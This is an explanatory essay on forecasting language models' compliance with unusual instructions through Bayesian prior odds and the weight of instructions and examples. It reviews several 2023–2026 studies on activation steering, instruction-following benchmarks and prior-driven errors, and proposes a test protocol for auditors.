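A recovered prior is useful only if it predicts behaviour the auditor hasn't already seen. Unusual instructions are a demanding test because training gives a model little guidance about them. Someone might ask a model to choose a wrong answer on purpose, to give advice without paragraph breaks, or to judge a football match in which misses score points. To predict the response, the auditor has to weigh the instruction against the model's prior on the usual task.

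### From prior odds to a forecast

By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, here called its weight. After an instruction and k worked examples,

odds on the unusual task = prior odds × weight of the instruction × (weight of one example)^k

Suppose the prior favours the usual task by 1000 to 1, the instruction favours the unusual task by 50 to 1, and each example favours the unusual task by 3 to 1. The instruction cuts the odds on the usual task from 1000:1 to 20:1, and each example then divides those odds by three.

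| Examples | Odds on the usual task | Probability of the unusual task | The same without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.13 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.31 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.20 |

A model that always acts on the more probable task would ignore the instruction until the third example and follow it from then on. A model that samples a task from its posterior would follow the instruction 5 per cent of the time with no examples and 57 per cent of the time with three. Taking logarithms gives the switch point directly:

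examples needed = log(1000 / 50) / log 3 ≈ 2.7

A rough estimate of the prior is often good enough, because the number of examples needed to make the model switch tasks depends on the logarithm of the prior odds. An auditor who overestimates those odds tenfold will predict the switch about two examples too late. Errors in the weight of each example matter more. If each example multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, the switch comes at the eighth example.

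An auditor can't prove that a task has zero prior weight, which would rule it out however many examples the prompt contained. If each example favors it by 3 to 1, a task with prior odds of one in a trillion would become more likely than not at the 26th example, and an auditor who stopped at 20 would see no sign of it. A task's absence from the training data doesn't prove that its weight is zero either, since small networks trained on enough regression tasks also handled new ones.

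### Sudden switches as examples accumulate

Without the instruction, the first two examples in the table raise the probability of the unusual task from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent. They supply nearly a third of the evidence needed for a switch, although they seem to have no effect. After four more examples the probability is 42 per cent, and the next example raises it to 69 per cent.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found delayed switches of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B. They showed the model up to 128 answers from a persona it rarely adopts, such as a psychopath or someone who believes that life has no meaning, and then asked whether it would say certain statements. The persona answered "yes" to half of the statements and "no" to the other half, so a model that always agreed would match it only half the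 time. With more examples, the share of the model's answers that fitted the persona changed slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off.

The team also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity. They computed the vector as the difference between the average activity on two contrasting sets of prompts. Their formula for the combined effect of steering and examples is

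log odds on the persona = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and b is the log prior odds. The constant γ sets how much evidence the examples provide, and α sets how quickly each further example adds less. The switch comes where the log odds reach zero:

N* = (−(a × m + b) / γ)^(1 / (1−α))

When each new example adds less evidence than the one before, the switch can come much later. In the earlier calculation, the log odds after the instruction were −3.0 and each example added 1.1. If α were 0.5 and the first example still added 1.1, the switch would come at the eighth example instead of the third.

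Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula's constants to the model's behaviour at some steering strengths and predicted its behaviour at the others. Across the five personas, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98, and the predicted and actual switch points had a correlation of 0.97. Positive steering made the switch happen earlier and negative steering delayed it, as the formula implies. The pattern also appeared when the team taught the model a scrambled set of sentiment labels.

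These predictions are good, but the team estimated b from the same kind of curve that b then helped to predict, rather than measuring the prior beforehand. High correlation is also a fairly lenient test. Any two curves that rise from near 0 to near 1 over a similar range will correlate strongly, and a formula that predicted every switch point at twice its true value would still correlate perfectly with the true values. Predicting the switch from the first few examples alone would be a harder test.

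Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior because it shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. An instruction that always carried the same weight would also do this, so behaviour alone can't show whether steering changes the prior or adds evidence. The formula also failed to predict the effect of very strong steering, and steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini, one of the other models they tried.

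### Instructions that oppose a model's defaults

To predict whether a model will follow an instruction, an auditor has to know how unusual the instruction is for that model. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) relies on expert judgment for this. Its developers listed conventions they saw in the data used to fine-tune chat models, such as commenting code and giving correct answers, and reversed them to get eight kinds of unusual instruction. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and other language models judge the answers.

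In the original English results, the best model, o3-high, scored 75.7 per cent. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports more recent scores of 80.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, 80.3 for Seed1.8 and 78.9 for GPT-5 High. GPT-5 scored 73.7 in the original English table, so the two sets aren't directly comparable, and most of the apparent progress since o3 could come from differences in how the tests were run.

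Scores for each kind of instruction are more informative than the totals. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 72 per cent when asked for code without comments and zero when asked for deliberately wrong answers. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B beat the non-reasoning version by 14 points overall but lost by 29 points in the question correction category. A single number for a model's resistance to unusual instructions would predict these results badly, so the auditor needs separate prior odds for each default.

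Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, observed some defaults before testing compliance. They studied coding agents, which edit files and run commands, and withheld each rule to see what nine models did without it. They counted a behaviour as the default if at least five of the nine agreed on it. They found defaults this way for 287 of the 642 rules in their library, and most of the remaining labels came from earlier annotation. They then scored 12 models on their compliance with 256 rules.

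Every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on rules that opposed the default than on all rules combined. This understates the effect, because about half of the scored cases involved opposing rules, which lowered the overall average too. The gap between those cases and the rest is about 12 points.

The result is in the direction that a prior over behaviour would predict, but its size is less certain. A language model helped decide 87 per cent of the verdicts, and replacing it with another changed many of them. Among the verdicts from automatic checks alone, the gap to the overall score averaged 13 points, though those checks covered a different mix of rules. Rules that oppose a default may also be harder to carry out for reasons unrelated to a prior.

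An instruction's weight also depends on where it appears. In a separate test with nine older models, Huang and colleagues placed conflicting rules in different parts of the agent's input. The models tended to follow rules in the system prompt, project files and the user's message over rules in the descriptions of tools and skills. An auditor who measures an instruction's weight in a user message should not assume it has the same weight in a tool description.

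A default can also differ between models. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore used each model's answer to a question with no formatting instructions as that model's baseline. An instruction to avoid lists opposed the default if the baseline answer contained a bulleted list, and otherwise required no change. The benchmark contains 5,000 instructions, each with three formatting requirements, and its developers discarded the easiest candidates.

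A model passed only if it satisfied an opposing requirement in every instruction where that requirement appeared. The pass rates of ten models were between 34 and 65 per cent, averaged over single requirements and sets of two and three. Kimi K3, the best of them, passed 80 per cent of the time on single requirements and 50 per cent on sets of three. The baseline also changed how models compared. Qwen3.6-27B satisfied all three requirements in an instruction slightly less often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it was three points better at departing from its own defaults.

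One baseline answer shows which way a model leans but not how strongly, since a model that answers with a list might do so 55 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. An auditor could sample the baseline many times to estimate the odds of a list. Suppose a model uses lists in 95 of 100 baseline answers (odds of 19 to 1) and in 20 of 100 answers after an instruction to avoid them (odds of 1 to 4). The instruction has reduced the odds of a list by a factor of 76.

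If an instruction against headings has the same weight, the auditor can predict its effect from how often a model uses headings by default. A model that uses them in 99 per cent of its answers without the instruction should still use them in about 57 per cent with it. A model that uses them half the time should almost stop. If both models complied equally well, their defaults would be of little use for predicting compliance.

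### When the right task gives the wrong answer

Correctly predicting which task a model will infer may not be enough to predict its answer, because the model also has a prior over answers. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued that a model trained to predict internet text should be sensitive to how probable a piece of text is, even in tasks with a single correct answer. They predicted that an improbable correct answer would cause errors and that an improbable input would matter less. In their experiments with Caesar ciphers, the models of the time deciphered a message better when the solution was a common string of words, although the steps were the same.

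*Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) examined these errors in Llama 3 8B. In one example, the model worked out every letter of "infidel" correctly and then wrote "infield". When it counted repeated letters, it did well on lengths such as 20 or 50 but got most other lengths wrong every time.

The team measured the prior by asking the model to guess the solution before it had seen the coded word. To find where in the network this prior was visible, they used the logit lens, which reads each layer's internal activity as if it were the final output. For each of 10,000 ciphers, they checked whether a layer ranked the possible answers in the same order as the model's initial guess. Most layers did so nearly always or almost never.

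They also tried to reduce the prior's influence by adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt or by fine-tuning the model. None of the test answers appeared in the fine-tuning data.

| Task | Original accuracy | With the added words | Whole model fine-tuned | Best single layer fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 11.5% | 49.2% | 37.5% | 72.3% |
| Caesar cipher | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
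| Forming acronyms | 12.8% | 46.3% | 97.5% | 99.9% |

The added words contain no information about how to count, so the improvement suggests that the model could already do more than its answers showed. But they barely helped with the cipher. Fine-tuning is weaker evidence of a hidden ability because it can also teach the task. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned on multiplication and on writing out a given number of letters, where no answer is common enough to bias the model, and found much smaller gains. After fine-tuning, counting errors also depended on the length of the sequence instead of being less common at round numbers.

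Two kinds of steering that should have reduced reliance on the prior did not help. Bigelow and colleagues' simple additive shift may therefore work for personas but not for every prior.

### Three failures that look alike

A model can fail to follow an unusual instruction because its prior for the usual task is strong, because it gives the instruction too little weight, or because it can't do the unusual task. An auditor can't tell which from the compliance rate alone. The table shows three invented models that sample a task from their posterior. Each follows the same unusual instruction 20 per cent of the time, and for each model an example gives 3-to-1 evidence for the task it demonstrates.

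| | Strong prior | Weak reading | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds on the usual task | 200 | 20 | 1 |
| Weight of the instruction | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Success once it attempts the unusual task | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Compliance with the instruction alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| With the instruction and three examples | 87% | 87% | 20% |
| With three examples and no instruction | 12% | 57% | 19% |

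Adding examples shows that the third model is unable to do the task, because it doesn't improve. While the instruction is present, added examples can't distinguish a model with a strong prior from one that gives instructions little weight, since only the ratio of prior odds to instruction weight matters. When the instruction is removed, the model with the strong prior needs five examples before it switches, and the other needs three.

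When the first two models answer incorrectly, they do the usual task instead of the requested one, whereas the third model's wrong answers usually fit neither task.

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tried to rule out inability to do the task as the reason a model fails to follow an unusual instruction. They told Qwen3.5 models to choose an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly under the ordinary instruction. The table shows how often the model still gave the ordinary answer after the unusual instruction, averaged over three wordings.

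| Parameters | Reading questions | Science questions | Film reviews | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96% | 80% | 94% | 61% |
| 2 billion | 98% | 92% | 84% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 81% | 36% | 37% | 20% |
| 9 billion | 25% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| 27 billion | 4% | 1% | 9% | 18% |

The smallest models nearly always fell back on the ordinary answer, and the largest seldom did, except in arithmetic. The results in between have to be compared with chance. A model choosing at random among four options would give the correct one 25 per cent of the time, so the 9-billion-parameter model's result on reading questions doesn't show that it understood the instruction. For film reviews, the rate expected by chance is 50 per cent.

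The arithmetic column is also difficult to interpret. The 2-billion model solved only about 11 of the 180 problems under the ordinary instruction, so its 22 per cent is based on very few cases. The measure also counts any answer other than the ordinary one as a success. If a model tried to double 34 and wrote 66, it would be counted as having complied. To check whether a model is able to do the unusual step, the auditor would have to test that step separately, for instance by asking the model to double 34.

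The effect of wording is better evidence about weak reading. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion model's failure rate averaged 57 per cent, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. Because failure rates can only range from 0 to 100 per cent, a deviation that large means the model nearly always failed with some wordings and nearly always complied with others. The sentences and the usual task didn't change, so a strong prior for that task can't explain the difference, and the weight the model gave the instruction must have changed.

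Farajidizaji and Raina describe the ordinary behaviour as a learned task prior but don't measure one, and acknowledge that their results show when models fail, not why. Larger models could do better because their prior is weaker or because they read better. Better reading seems more likely, because larger models also did the ordinary tasks better, but the study can't show which explanation is right.

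### Controls in pictures of three-legged peacocks

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate the causes. It tests models that take both images and text, using pictures edited to contradict what a model would expect. A model shown a peacock with three legs may answer "two" because it can't count the legs or because it relies on what it knows about birds. Other edits changed an animal's colour, the shape of a traffic sign, the direction an object faced, or the relative position of two objects.

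The team compared these altered pictures with ordinary ones, in which knowledge and visual evidence agree. Prompts contained up to 32 examples, and each possible answer appeared equally often, so a model could not improve by learning which answer was common. The model should improve on both kinds of picture if the examples taught only the format of the answer, but mainly on the altered pictures if the examples helped it overcome a prior.

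| Model | Change on altered pictures with 16 examples | Change on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | +15.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | +27.2 points | +2.9 points |

The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the altered pictures. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 11.5 points on the direction of objects. Shuffling the answers in the examples barely changed what these small models did, which suggests that the examples' content had little weight for them. Their small gains therefore aren't evidence of a stronger prior.

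Wang and colleagues also weakened the prior directly, without giving any examples, by blocking the parts of the image that the network represented as, say, "peacock". Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy at counting legs then rose by 14 percentage points. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts helped less. Because the model saw no examples, better reading of examples can't explain this gain. Fang and colleagues used a similar control in their robot test when they removed the familiar object from the scene.

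To test for inability, the team had models count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, a task where no prior knowledge could mislead them. The models counted badly, and a few examples didn't reliably help. For 10 and 15 shapes, accuracy was lower with examples than without.

Poor counting may also explain why 16 examples raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on animals' legs by 32.6 points for altered pictures but lowered it by 7.0 points for ordinary ones. Suppose the model either recalls how many legs an animal has or counts them. Suppose also that recall is always right for ordinary pictures and always wrong for altered ones, while counting is right 82 per cent of the time for both. If the examples move 40 per cent of its answers from recall to counting, accuracy rises by about 33 points on altered pictures and falls by about 7 on ordinary ones.

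Two unknowns can always fit two results like these, so the match doesn't test the explanation. But the fit also predicts that the model should count correctly about 82 per cent of the time when the animal is unfamiliar and there is nothing to recall.

### When examples are a poor control

An auditor who uses examples to look for a strong prior assumes that the examples provide evidence for the unusual task. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which examples made models worse. The models read descriptions of penalty shootouts with altered rules and had to name the winner. In one version, a miss scored a point, and in another, the team with fewer points won. The task required only counting up to five for each team.

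Without examples, models that don't reason before answering were right about 90 per cent of the time, and the two reasoning models were always right. Scores were lower with three worked examples, but the questions were also harder. The team drew the examples and the test question from the half of the questions on which models had done worst, whereas the test without examples used all of them. The harder questions could account for the drop, or examples could sometimes distract models from a clear rule. Asking the same questions with and without examples would show whether the examples themselves lower scores.

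The gap between models that reason and models that don't is also ambiguous. Reasoning may help a model apply the stated rule, which would give the instruction more weight, or it may prevent counting errors. The ordinary rules, under which hits score points, provide a control. If the models that don't reason make as many mistakes under those rules, the unusual rule isn't the cause.

### Which studies predicted anything from a prior

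Researchers can test an audit by measuring the prior and then using it to predict the model's behaviour. Observing the behaviour first and then citing a prior to explain it does not test the audit. The studies differ in how much the researchers knew about the prior before the test.

| Study | What it knew about the prior beforehand | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Bigelow and colleagues | No independent measure; they fitted it to the same kind of behaviour | Probabilities and switch points at other steering strengths |
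| Huang and colleagues | Observed defaults of nine models for some rules, labels for others | Direction only: less compliance with opposing rules |
| Gao and colleagues | One free answer for each model and question | Nothing; the answer defined what to score |
| *Embers of Autoregression* | How common an answer is in text | Direction only: more errors on rare answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model's ranking of answers in a blind guess | Nothing about single errors; they compared the ranking with internal activity |
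| Wang and colleagues | Which answer ordinary knowledge favours | Direction only: larger gains on altered pictures |
| *Inverse IFEval*, Farajidizaji and Raina, Albright and colleagues | An assumption about what is usual | Nothing from a measured prior |

Most of the predictions of direction were correct, which is some support for the Bayesian description. But most of them also follow from the weaker theory that models do familiar things better than unfamiliar ones. None of these studies measured the strength of a prior over tasks in one setting and used it to forecast a compliance rate or a switch point in another. Such a test could use existing material. For example, the priors that Cheng and colleagues fitted to random ciphers could be used to predict which shifts a model will get wrong in real ciphers.

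The calculation at the start of this section suggests how to run the test:

1. Choose an unusual task that the model does well when nothing competes with it.
2. Give the model examples of the task without an instruction, and record the log odds after each one. Their starting point gives the prior odds, and their slope gives the weight of an example.
3. Measure the weight of a similarly worded instruction on a different pair of tasks.
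4. Write down the forecast for the instruction combined with zero to five examples, and then collect the answers.

With the earlier numbers, step 2 would show a switch at the seventh example and prior odds of 1000 to 1. Step 3 would give the instruction a weight of 50, so the auditor would forecast a switch at the third example. If the log odds follow a curve rather than a straight line, the auditor should fit a fading weight like the one in Bigelow and colleagues' formula.

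An auditor can tell how much the measured prior improves a forecast by comparing it with forecasts made without that prior. An auditor who assumed even prior odds would expect 98 per cent compliance from the instruction alone, whereas the measured prior implies 5 per cent. A stronger baseline is the model's average compliance with other unusual instructions, which an auditor can calculate from an ordinary benchmark without estimating a prior. The measured prior must predict compliance more accurately than that average on instructions that weren't used to estimate the prior.
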